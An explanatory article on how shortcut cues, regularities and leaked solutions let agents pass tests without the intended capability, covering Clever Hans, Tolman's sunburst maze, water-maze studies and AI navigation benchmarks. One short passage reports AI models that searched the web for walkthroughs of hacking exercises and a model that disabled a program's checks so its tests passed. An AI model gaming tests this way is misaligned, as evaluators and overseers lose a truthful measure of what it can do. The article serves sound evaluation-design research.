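# Shortcut cues and leaked goal information in tests of AI agents

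## How a cue can produce success without the capability being tested

A shortcut cue is a feature of a test environment that lets an agent succeed without the ability the test was meant to measure. Psychologists encountered the problem in rat mazes decades before there were artificial agents to test. It has since appeared in simulated mazes, video games, and the software and web tasks that companies use to compare their AI systems. Typically, an agent reaches the goal every time, and its designers conclude that it has learned to navigate. Later, someone notices that a lamp always hung above the goal, or that the goal never moved.

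### The parts of a test

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it over many steps. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a maze, a game, a folder of program code or a website. A goal is a state of the environment that the agent should bring about, such as a mouse being on the square with the cheese. The agent's policy is the rule that selects its next action based on its goal and what it has observed so far. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent only as such a policy. This definition is deliberately minimal and leaves open whether the agent uses anything like a map or a plan to choose its actions, which is often what testers need to find out.

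A grader is the program, model or person that scores a run. Agents built on language models also have a harness, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing such an agent means testing the model and the harness together. The guide also separates the trace, the full record of one run, from the outcome. An agent may write in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

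Many of these tests aim to show that an agent has a world model, but papers use that term inconsistently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term for a representation of the present state alone. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose neural network represents the robot's position on a simplified floor plan somewhere in its internal activity. They explicitly do not require that the network can simulate the results of an action. Richens and colleagues do require that a world model can predict the next state from the current state and an action.

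A representation of the present state gives a robot vacuum cleaner its position on a floor plan. A predictive model adds that driving forward from there will end against the sofa. A planner needs such predictions because it compares actions it has not yet taken. A world model in this stronger sense is internal information sufficient to predict what will happen in the environment after each action.

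Success at a single task does not show that a system has a world model under either usage. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The table would seem to qualify under a purely predictive definition, since it contains all the information. The dispute is about whether "model" describes what a system can predict or how it does so.

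### Cues, regularities, leaked solutions and tampering

Suppose a maze test is meant to show that an agent can learn mazes. A goal cue is anything the agent can perceive that indicates where or what the goal is, such as a light over the exit or a floor tile of a different colour. The agent needs no memory to follow the cue, and can do so even in a maze it has never entered.

A regularity that stands in for the goal is harder to spot than a light marking the exit, because no single maze shows it. If the exit lies in the north-east corner of every training maze, "go north-east" works exactly as well as "find the exit". When someone moves the exit, the light moves with it, but an agent that has learned to go north-east still goes north-east. Regularities also occur in tasks without navigation. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which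 an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, so the order of the variables revealed the direction of every causal link.

A leaked solution gives the agent the answer or the full way to reach it, such as a route chalked on the maze floor or the repaired version of a program left where the agent can read it. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their examples include models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of the hacking exercises they were supposed to solve.

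Following a shortcut cue is different from manipulating the grader, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. In one of their cases, a model disabled the checks inside a program so that the program's tests would pass, and so obtained the score without reaching the goal. An agent that follows a light, a habit or a chalked route does reach the exit, so even a grader that has not been tampered with will record a success.

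Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, using two conditions. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target capability. Grader gaming breaks outcome validity. Cues, regularities and leaked solutions can break task validity, and improving the grader won't fix that.

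### A cue is a leak only relative to a claim

A driver who follows the signs to the airport shows that he can read signs. If the examiner wanted to test whether he remembered the route, sign reading is a confound, meaning a second explanation for his success that the test did not rule out. Whether a cue is a leak therefore depends on the claim someone draws from the score. It is a leak if that claim assumes that the agent did not have the cue.

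*Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze research, describes two versions of a task in which a rat swims to an escape platform in a pool. In the standard version, the platform is invisible and the rat starts from a different position each time, so it has to learn the platform's location from objects around the pool. In the cued version, the platform is visible and moves around during training, and the behaviour under study is swimming straight to it. If the platform were visible in the standard version, the rat could reach it without having learned its location.

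Studies of people use the same logic. *Age-related changes in decision making with different wayfinding strategies* reports an experiment with five mazes, each of which enforces one way of navigating. In one maze, the twelve intersections look identical, so participants have to memorise a sequence of turns to reach the goal. In another, the experimenters told participants to head for an exotic-looking tree that marked the goal. If that tree were in the maze of identical intersections, a participant could reach the goal with much less memorising.

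A score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needed that capability to succeed. Shao and colleagues call a test that meets this condition protocol-valid. They add that an agent can follow the rules and still make its score useless as a measurement, for example by searching the web, reusing a stored result or opening a file. This makes Hamin and Edelman's preferred term, "cheating", a little awkward because it suggests rule-breaking, although their definition is also based on the gap between what a task should measure and how someone implemented it.

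An agent can sometimes pass a test without either a cue or the capability being tested. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes deliberately impossible airline requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. Doing nothing coincided with the right behaviour on the impossible requests, so the empty-response agent could pass them without being able to look up ticket rules.

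### Three agents on a five-by-five grid

All this can be checked by hand on an open grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in the bottom left cell and moves one cell right, left, up or down at each step. In training, the goal is always in the top right cell and a light always marks it. A run ends in success as soon as the agent enters the goal cell.

The three policies are a fixed route, a light follower and a planner. The fixed route is a list of eight moves, four right and then four up, that the agent follows regardless of what it perceives. The light follower moves right until the light is straight above it, and then moves up. The planner is the only one that predicts where a move will take it. It stores a map of the grid with the goal marked, ignores the light, and computes a shortest path, going right first when it has a choice.

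All three score 100%, and their traces are identical move for move, so reading the record of the runs would not tell them apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a layout non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for a stand-in goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true one ("go to the lit goal"). Every training layout here is non-distinguishing, so adding more of the same kind would not help. A few exceptions may not help much either. If one layout in a hundred puts the goal somewhere else, the fixed route still scores at least 99%, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when such layouts are rare enough, a policy that pursues the stand-in goal can still count as close to optimal in ordinary training.

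*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcut learning, in which a system acquires a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by where the shape sat in the image, and it fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted the shape. As long as the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, nobody could tell from the network's score which rule it was using.

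To separate the three agents, someone has to change the grid.

| Change | Fixed route | Light follower | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and its light move to the top left | Fails: ends in the top right | Succeeds | Fails: goes to the remembered corner |
| The light goes out; the goal stays | Succeeds | Fails: has nothing to follow | Succeeds |
| The light alone moves to the top left; the goal stays | Succeeds | Fails: goes to the light | Succeeds |
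| A wall fills the fourth cell of the bottom row; goal and light stay | Fails: ends on the top row, two cells short | Fails: pushes against the wall | Succeeds: marks the wall on its map and goes round |

No single change distinguishes all three. The fixed route and the planner both get full marks under the two changes that test for reliance on the light, the obvious cue to suspect, and both fail when the lit goal is moved. Their results differ only in the test with the wall.

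The planner in the top row of the table fails even though it has an accurate model of the grid, because it heads for a particular place when the designers wanted it to head for the lit goal. So neither success before the goal moves nor failure afterward is good evidence of whether an agent has a world model.

Passing the wall also doesn't prove that an agent plans. A light follower with one extra rule, "if something blocks the way right, step up", can get past this wall without a map. A harder layout would stop it, with one barrier across the second row from the bottom that has a gap at the right-hand end, and another across the fourth row that has a gap at the left-hand end. The only route then goes right, up, left, up and right again. It takes sixteen moves instead of eight, and four of them lead away from the light.

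Testers can also move the agent's starting point. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a small maze and computed the probability that each path came from a goal-directed agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. On the open five-by-five grid, moving the start would not distinguish these two policies. Four moves right and four moves up end in the top right corner from any cell, because the outer walls absorb the surplus moves. Whether a change is informative depends on the layout, so it helps to work out beforehand what each candidate policy would do.

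The same problem arises in tests of animals. In *Easy Rider*, monkeys drove a powered wheelchair through a maze and made virtually no errors by the end of training. They could have been returning to a place, repeating a sequence of turns or following a visual cue. The researchers could tell which only by adding trials in which these strategies led to different choices. When the monkeys had to choose between following the cue and repeating the turns, they mostly repeated the turns.

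### Why partial success proves little

Suppose the lit goal now moves to a random one of the 24 cells other than the start. The fixed route enters eight of those cells, four along the bottom row and four up the right-hand column, so it hits the goal in 8 cases out of 24, or 33%, without using the goal's location. The planner that heads for the old corner does equally well, because every shortest path between opposite corners of this grid enters eight cells. An agent with no ability to pursue the lit goal would therefore score 33% on this grid, so a report that the agent "still finds the goal a third of the time" is not evidence of even a weakened ability to pursue it.

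The remedy is to calculate that base rate and compare results against it. Langosco and colleagues did this for a video game by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the target would run into it by accident. Repeating the test also helps. A single hit on a randomly placed goal is weak evidence, because an agent that always reaches the goal is only three times as likely to score one as an agent that follows the fixed route. If the goal is placed at random again for each trial, an agent following the fixed route has a 1 in 243 chance of hitting it five times in a row.

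Scores between the base rate and 100% are harder to interpret, since an agent may mix strategies. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. *Modeling the Contributions of Basal Ganglia and Hippocampus to Spatial Navigation* describes a computer model of a rat swimming to a visible platform. After the platform moved, the model reached it in every run when it used the cue alone, and in 87% of runs when following the cue competed with returning to the remembered place. In some of the successful runs it swam to the old location first, a detour that a grader recording only arrivals would have missed.

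## A lamp above the food: maze experiments from 1946 to 2026

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to read, count and add, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans was shown a card with a number on it, he tapped the right number in 98% of trials if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% if no one had. In another test, the horse's owner and Pfungst each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

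The questioners involuntarily leaked the answer to Hans through their movements. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

Pfungst traced the signal to vision by fitting the horse, Hans, with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly hidden the effect. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked over the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. The owner counted these doubtful trials as trials without sight, which would have given Hans a score of about 53% when he couldn't see the questioner and made vision seem unnecessary.

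### The sunburst maze

A rat alone in a maze has no questioner to watch, but the apparatus can still reveal the goal. The best-known example comes from the laboratory of Edward Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist who was arguing with stimulus-response psychologists about what rats learn in a maze. They held that a rat learns to make certain movements in response to certain stimuli, while Tolman held that it learns to expect food at a certain place.

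Both sides predicted that a hungry rat would run the familiar route, so watching it do so could not show which side was right. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which a rat expects food at a location if it takes the path that points straight there when its usual path is blocked and several others are opened. Maze researchers call such a new, direct path a shortcut. The word is confusing here because taking this shortcut is the intended capability, whereas shortcut learning means succeeding without the intended capability.

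The training route began on a narrow path leading to a round table about 90 cm across. The rat crossed the table, left through a walled alley straight ahead, turned left, right and right again, and ran along a final stretch of about 1.5 metres to the food. The only light in the room was a desk lamp with a 5-watt bulb, which stood 15 cm behind the food box and shone along that last stretch.

Fifty-six female rats learned the route over four days, starting close to the food and then from further and further back. Each made five complete runs. On the fifth day, the experimenters blocked the end of the alley and removed the food box and everything else beyond the alley except the lamp. They added 18 new paths radiating from the table at ten-degree intervals. Twelve were 1.8 metres long, but the six on the far left were only 60 cm because the room was too small. Path 6, counting from the right,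 ended about 10 cm from where the entrance to the food box had been.

Three rats refused to choose a path, and 19 of the other 53 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. If the rats had picked at random among the twelve long paths, about four would have done so. Nine rats took path 1, at the right-hand edge, and only 9% took one of the two paths nearest the blocked alley. The rats spent three and a half minutes on average exploring before they chose. They went back to the alley, circled the table and went 30 to 45 cm along various paths before turning back.

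Tolman and colleagues concluded that at least some of the rats had learned where the food was, and not just a series of turns, which would have been useless with the alley blocked. They compared the rats to a person who believes there is bread in the kitchen. That belief doesn't correspond to any single movement, because the way to the kitchen depends on where the person is standing.

### The lamp, and Tolman's answer

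The lamp is a problem because every training run had ended with the rat running straight at it and finding food, and it was still on during the test. A rat that had learned only to approach the light would have had good reason to take path 6 or one of its neighbours. It would even have met the 1946 definition of expecting food at a location, which depends only on the path the rat takes.

Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that the rats had faced the lamp head-on in training, while on path 6 its light reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. If that was similar enough to the training condition to attract rats, paths 5 and 7, at 40 and 60 degrees, should have attracted them too, but only five rats took either path. The researchers accepted that the rats needed the lamp, but argued that it served as a landmark from which a rat could work out where the food had been.

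This is a decent argument, but it relies on knowing what the rats saw. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a review of every published experiment with the maze, point out that the lamp had a reflector and that nobody knows how it looked from each path. The rats also explored before choosing a path, so they could have looked for the view most like the one they remembered. The room was dark and had no other deliberate landmark, so it is hard to tell whether the rats used the lamp to locate the food or just walked towards the lamp. Moving the lamp between training and test might have helped, but Tolman and colleagues left it where it was.

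The 1946 result was also a problem for stimulus-response theory, which most naturally predicted that rats would choose the paths most like the one they had practised. Hardly any did. Attraction to the lamp could explain this within the theory, but the experiment gave no more direct evidence for that attraction than for a mental map.

Two years later, Tolman gave his view its lasting name, "cognitive map". He wrote that his opponents pictured the brain as a telephone exchange connecting incoming stimuli to outgoing responses, while he pictured something more like a map control room. Most psychologists and philosophers have since taken him to mean that rats have a map-like representation in their heads. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the map was a metaphor in a dispute among behaviourists, and that Tolman called such concepts "merely an aid to thinking".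 Two of Tolman's contemporaries took a similar view, accepting that the maze experiments were a problem for stimulus-response theorists but finding the positive case for maps unclear.

### Moving the lamp or taking it away

Duvelle and Grieves describe close copies of the experiment that other laboratories ran in 1947 and 1958. The researchers trained rats with a light by the food or on the opposite side of the maze, then moved the light for the test. The rats chose paths towards the light no more often than chance. A 1948 version used a full circle of paths, with the food and the light on one side and the start of the training route on the other. Most rats took a path next to the old route, which led directly away from both the food and the light.

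Young, Greenberg and Paton (1967), in *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps*, removed all visual cues. Their rats still tended to take right-hand paths, roughly towards the food, which at first seemed to support Tolman. The tendency disappeared when the researchers changed the training route so that it had equal numbers of left and right turns and ended with a left. A habit of turning right could therefore have produced the first result. Tolman's route had the same imbalance, with one left turn followed by two rights. But such a habit does not explain why the 1946 rats preferred path 6 to the paths on either side of it.

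In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), 60 volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and searched a copy of the maze for a packet of crisps. After seven training runs, each person faced the blocked alley and the 18 new corridors. One group of 20 had a light above the goal throughout, a second never had one, and a third had a light that moved to the other side of the maze for the test.

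With the light in place, the median choice fell between paths 6 and 7, close to the direct path. Without it, the median was path 9, right beside the old route, a statistically significant difference. So a cue near the goal can produce Tolman's result in people who otherwise show no sign of it. When the light was moved to lie in the direction of path 14, the median choice was again path 9, so people were not simply walking towards the light. The light seems to have helped only when it agreed with what else people had learned, although the difference between the fixed-light and moved-light groups narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance.

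Wilson and Wilson also asked everyone to point to the goal from the centre of the maze and to draw a plan of the maze. All three groups pointed about equally well, with average errors of 26 to 33 degrees, and most of the plans were fairly accurate. The people who drew better plans did not choose better paths. Wilson and Wilson suspect that the volunteers worked out the plan only when asked. If so, they had enough information for a rough map but chose a corridor by some other means.

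Doner, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, ran three more virtual versions at the University of Arizona. Participants repeatedly either stuck close to the route they had learned or headed for the light, and some headed for the light even after the experimenters had moved it. Adding distant landmarks barely changed the share of participants who took the direct path, from 13.2% to 13.6%. In the third experiment, participants walked on a treadmill so that they could feel their own movements. Their choices leaned somewhat more towards the goal, but the same two strategies still dominated.

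### Eighty years of results together

Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. For each experiment, they simulated random choices and recorded which kind of path the subjects chose more often than they would by chance.

| Preferred path | Share of experiments | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the old route | 32% | Repeating the trained movement; attraction to central paths or walls |
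| None above chance | 26% | Exploration, anxiety or confusion in a new maze |
| Direct path to the goal | 17% | A map, a visible cue, or adding up past movements |
| Another path with no special feature | 13% | Unclear |
| Outermost path | 6% | Exploring edges; preferring the dark |
| Towards a light or similar cue | 6% | Approaching the cue |

The 17% amounts to eight experiments and is probably too high, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties in favour of the direct path. One of the eight involved four blind rats. In another, the direct path was also next to the old route, and the same researcher did not reproduce the preference in a second experiment. None of the six studies published in the twenty years after 1946 reproduced Tolman's result. Journals are also less likely to publish failures, so the true share may be even lower.

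Duvelle and Grieves think many animals chose the neighbouring paths because they were repeating the direction they had learned to take from the table. If the rats had been trying to get round the obstruction and rejoin the old route, they should have favoured whichever neighbouring path was more likely to cross it. Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across the experiments.

The review also weakens the standard criticism of the 1946 experiment. Subjects headed for a light more often than chance in only 6% of the experiments, and all of those were on people. The lamp was a confound because Tolman's design could not rule out that his rats had followed it, but results from later rats suggest that they probably hadn't.

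The rats' actual choices remain unexplained. The rats came from lines bred for good or bad performance in a different maze, where they had just trained for 18 days, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the same strains. The scoring was also odd. When eight rats first chose one of the short paths, Tolman and colleagues recorded their next choice instead. Four of the eight then took path 1, so this can account for at most four of the 19 rats on path 6. The rats may also have used their home cages as a cue, but no one knows where the cages were in 1946. A year later, one of Tolman's co-authors found that rats in another maze oriented themselves by their home cages, which stood in the same room, and performed very differently once the cages were gone.

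None of this refutes cognitive maps in general, as Duvelle and Grieves say explicitly. The theory also rests on other behavioural experiments and on brain recordings, including recordings of cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The sunburst maze is a poor test of whether a rat has a map, because a rat may have an excellent map and not use it when the maze has suddenly changed shape. In one replication, 53% of the rats made no choice at all. Rats can also find the direct path without a map by adding up their own movements during training, which is called path integration. Computer models that do this also take the direct path, but their errors normally lead them to choose the neighbouring paths some of the time, and Tolman's rats avoided those paths.

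### Hiding the platform

Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024), in *Rodent maze studies*, warn that a dominant cue close to the goal encourages animals to head straight for the cue, while overlapping landmarks further away encourage them to learn where the goal is. Researchers can compare the two strategies in the water maze, the pool with an escape platform described earlier.

Morris ran the founding experiment, reported in *Spatial localization does not require the presence of local cues* (1981), with four groups of rats in a pool of opaque water. For each group, the platform was either just above or just below the surface, and it either stayed in one place or moved. All the groups learned quickly except the one whose platform was both hidden and moving.

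The rats with a visible, moving platform must have been going to the cue, because there was no fixed place to remember. Those with a hidden, fixed platform could not see it and must have relied on something else, such as the position of objects around the room. The fourth group's failure is evidence against a leak, because rats that could smell or otherwise detect a submerged platform should have found it wherever it was. A visible platform that never moves is like Tolman's lamp, because the cue and the place coincide and a rat could succeed by using either.

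The varied starting points in the standard task rule out a memorised series of movements, but Hamilton (2008) cautions that success still does not prove that a rat is navigating to a precise location. *Morris water maze* (Morris, 2008) describes a more direct check, the probe trial, in which the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim for 60 seconds. A well-trained rat repeatedly crosses the platform's former location before it searches elsewhere. A rat that had been relying on some trace of the platform itself would have no reason to do that.

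Researchers studying drugs and brain damage also use the visible platform to test a rat's sight and motivation. A treated rat that cannot find the hidden platform may have lost its memory for places, or it may just see badly or not care about getting out. If the problem is sight or motivation, the rat should also struggle when the platform is visible. Morris considers this a useful first check but doubts how sensitive it is, since a rat may see well enough to spot a platform but not well enough to use the landmarks around the room. Some researchers have reported that blind rats do surprisingly well in the pool, except in probe trials.

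## Navigation agents tested without sight, 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers manipulated the inputs to navigation agents to find out what the agents were relying on, sometimes removing their sight altogether. Removing a single cue is easier with a neural network than with an animal, because the experimenter controls every input to the network, while a blindfolded rat can still use its nose and whiskers.

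The agents from this period, mostly small networks trained from scratch on one kind of task, are now mainly of historical interest. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen general-purpose models on navigation and question answering in places they had to explore, and the best approached or surpassed a human tester. The older tests are still useful because a strong agent can also succeed by relying on shortcuts.

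### Mazes with marked walls

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016) proposed that an agent could learn to navigate as a by-product of learning to maximise reward. The researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and gave them no map or path planner. Each agent saw a small colour image of the view ahead in a 3D maze and earned 10 points for reaching the goal. It then reappeared elsewhere in the maze and could return to the goal for more points until time ran out.

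The mazes had varied textures and visual cues, and the agents were tested in the same layouts they had trained in. In two "static" mazes, the goal also stayed in one place, so an agent could do well by learning which way to turn at each view, without knowing where the goal was.

Some of the agents that Mirowski and colleagues tested had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone. The best of them still found the goal in all 100 test runs in both static mazes. The top five averaged 83% of an expert human's score in the small maze and 47% in the large one. Mirowski and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read an agent's location from its internal activity. For a memoryless agent in the small static maze, the classifier picked the right one of 50 locations 64% of the time. Since that agent had only the current image, the view alone must often have shown where it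 was.

Mirowski and colleagues warned that a good score did not necessarily mean that an agent had learned to locate itself or build a map. They therefore added mazes in which the goal moved between episodes but stayed put within each one. An agent that remembers where it found the goal should return to it faster than it first reached it. In the small maze, the best agent took 14.0 seconds to find the goal and 7.1 seconds on average to return. In the large maze it took 15.4 and 15.0 seconds, a difference too small to suggest memory. The clearest result came from an I-shaped maze with the goal in one of four arms, where the best agent's time fell from 8.8 to 2.5 seconds while a memoryless agent's time barely changed.

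So some agents remembered where the goal was. But they always navigated a maze they knew from training, and the results did not show whether they could learn their way around a new one.

### Known maps and new maps

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested a simplified version of one of these agents, varying the map, the goal and the starting point separately. They also randomised the wall textures so that an agent could not learn to recognise places by them.

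The first measure was the time an agent took to find the goal initially, divided by its average time to reach it on later visits. An agent that needs 300 steps the first time and 100 on each return has a ratio of 3, while one that learns nothing from finding the goal has a ratio of about 1. The second measure was the distance the agent travelled on its return trips divided by the length of the shortest routes, so 1 is ideal.

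| Map | Goal | Start | Faster on return? | Close to the shortest route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Not expected: goal known from training | Yes |
| Fixed | Fixed | Random | Not expected: goal known from training | Yes |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Yes | No |
| Fixed | Random | Random | Yes | No |
| Random | Random | Random | No | No |

In the last condition, agents trained on up to 1,000 maps and tested on 100 new ones were no faster on return visits. Training on 100 maps instead of 10 raised their reward, but training on 1,000 did not raise it further. Dhiman and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned a general way of wandering that worked tolerably well in most mazes.

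In two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, although the second varied widely. In the first maze, the agents set off in whichever direction they were facing.

This undercut the claim that navigation had emerged from reward, because "using a map" had covered two abilities. One is knowing a particular layout after millions of steps of practice in it. The other is exploring an unfamiliar place and then using what was found there. There was good evidence only for the first. The agents trained on 1,000 maps also failed to return faster on ten maps from their training set, so unfamiliarity can't have been the whole problem. A network of this design may have been unable to store that many layouts or to learn a better method.

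### A maze without a skyline

Another agent from 2018 did get faster on maps it had never seen. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) introduced MERLIN, a DeepMind agent that learns to predict its observations and stores compressed records of them in a large memory. In each test, it had 90 seconds in a newly generated set of rooms. Whenever it reached the goal, the simulator moved it to a random room and it had to find its way back.

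The rooms had paintings and patterned walls and floors, which could help the agent only at close range. A fixed skyline of skyscrapers was visible in the distance. It could work as a compass but couldn't mark the goal, which was in a different place on every map. Wayne and colleagues built a "No Skyline" variant, in which the agent had to rely on the nearby cues.

Without the skyline, MERLIN's visits to the goal fell from 40 to 29 per test. Professional game testers dropped from 31 to 29, and two comparison agents stayed at 24. MERLIN had evidently been using the skyline more than the testers or the other agents, but it still beat the comparison agents without it. Their scores presumably stayed the same because they had never learned to use the skyline, so an unchanged score after a cue is removed does not always indicate a better navigator.

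The agents had trained in rooms with and without a skyline, so their scores measure how well they could learn to navigate without one. An agent trained only with a skyline might have done much worse when tested without it.

### Answering questions without entering the house

In Embodied Question Answering, a benchmark from 2018, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It sees only the view ahead, so it is supposed to find the car, look at it and answer.

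An input-removal baseline checks whether a task requires an input it is supposed to need, such as sight. The tester blanks out that input or leaves it out of the system, trains a new agent on the remaining inputs, and gives it the same test with the same scoring. If the new agent does about as well as an agent with every input, the missing input wasn't necessary for that score.

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a program that received only the question and never entered the house. The program turned each word into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and passed the result to a simple classifier that picked an answer. It answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) later compared the program's results with those of full systems, including its own, and also reported how much closer each agent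 got to the target object.

| System | Correct answers, starting 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away | Metres gained, from 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% | −0.44 |
| PACMAN with reinforcement learning | 50.2% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 1.51 |
| Neural Modular Control with reinforcement learning | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% | 1.70 |
| Wu and colleagues' system | 52.9% | 48.0% | 47.3% | 2.36 |

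The question-only program beat all the full systems except when they started about a metre from the object. Always giving the most common answer scored only 17.2%, so the full systems would have looked quite good against that baseline.

The shortcut arose because questions were repeated and some answers were much more common than others. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, where they referred to other houses. A program that gave each question's most common training answer scored 48.5%. The benchmark's designers had already removed questions whose answers were too predictable, but considerable bias remained. The question-only program correctly answered just over half the questions about colours and rooms, but only 9% of those about what was on, above, below or next to something. These spatial questions had few training examples and more varied answers.

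Anand and colleagues concluded that the full systems made poor use of what they saw. Wu and colleagues' navigation figures suggest a more specific explanation. Agents that started 50 actions away were 11 metres from the object on average, and the best earlier system stopped only 1.7 metres closer. That system may have used what it saw well, but in the wrong part of the house.

The question-only agent's navigation was random, and it ended slightly further from the object at all three distances. The program cannot move, so these figures presumably describe random movements paired with its answers. Wu and colleagues recommended scoring navigation as well as answers, which would expose an agent of this kind but not one that walks up to the object and still answers from the wording of the question.

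### One input at a time

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) applied the method to three datasets. They replaced the images or the language with zeros and retrained each network without changing its design or size. Some agents received neither images nor language, only their own previous action and a list of available moves.

The largest gain Thomason and colleagues reported, 29 points, came from Embodied Question Answering. They tested question answering separately from navigation, using the last five views from an ideal route to the object. A version given only language scored 48.8%, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. They calculated that baseline themselves because the benchmark had not published one for this part. They traced the gain to bias in the answers. For example, half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were grey. The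 version with both language and vision scored 64.0%, so sight did help once the agent was in the right place.

In the second dataset, Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. In unfamiliar homes, an agent without sight reached the destination 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. An agent with neither sight nor directions reached it 17.1% of the time, slightly more often than the published baseline, which walked a few steps in a random direction. An agent could memorise regularities in the routes, such as their typical length and the rarity of left turns immediately after right turns. It could also tell from the list of available moves when something was blocking its way.

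The blind agent's lead depended on a training method that always moved the agents along the correct route, whatever action they chose. When the agents' own actions determined their route during training, the full agent scored 21.8% and the best single-input agent 13.9%. The blind agent, using only directions, had beaten a poorly trained sighted agent, which does not show that sight was unnecessary for the task.

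The third dataset, IQUAD, showed that careful design can prevent much of this. It used randomly generated room contents to balance the answers. A language-only agent scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, and a vision-only agent scored 43.5%. The full agent scored 88.3%.

### Blind agents that build maps

Removing sight can also strengthen the evidence that an agent has formed a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that had no vision, hearing or touch. Each agent received the goal's coordinates relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west, and exact readings of its own position and heading. The study tested whether the agent could find a way through an unknown building to a known point, so giving it the goal's location was not a leak. The agent had no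 landmarks to follow and could detect walls only by failing to move.

The blind agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of runs, tested in 18 digital copies of buildings they had never visited. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger dataset, succeeded in 94.0% of runs. The blind agents took less direct routes, with an efficiency of 62.9% compared with 83.0%. This measure divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path and counts failures as zero.

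Reaching the goal did not require a map. The blind agents spent most of their time close to walls, and following walls is an old technique in robotics. A Bug algorithm heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it can continue. With a hint about whether to go left or right, this algorithm reached the goal every time, although its efficiency was only 46%. Evidence that the agents built maps therefore has to come from what they remembered.

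Wijmans and colleagues first limited the agents' memory. Agents that could use only their current readings almost never succeeded, and performance improved with more memory, up to about 1,000 past steps. The researchers then copied an agent's memory at the end of a journey into a second blind agent, which had to make the same journey from the start. The second agent cut out detours, sometimes crossing floor that the first had never visited, and its efficiency was 85.0%.

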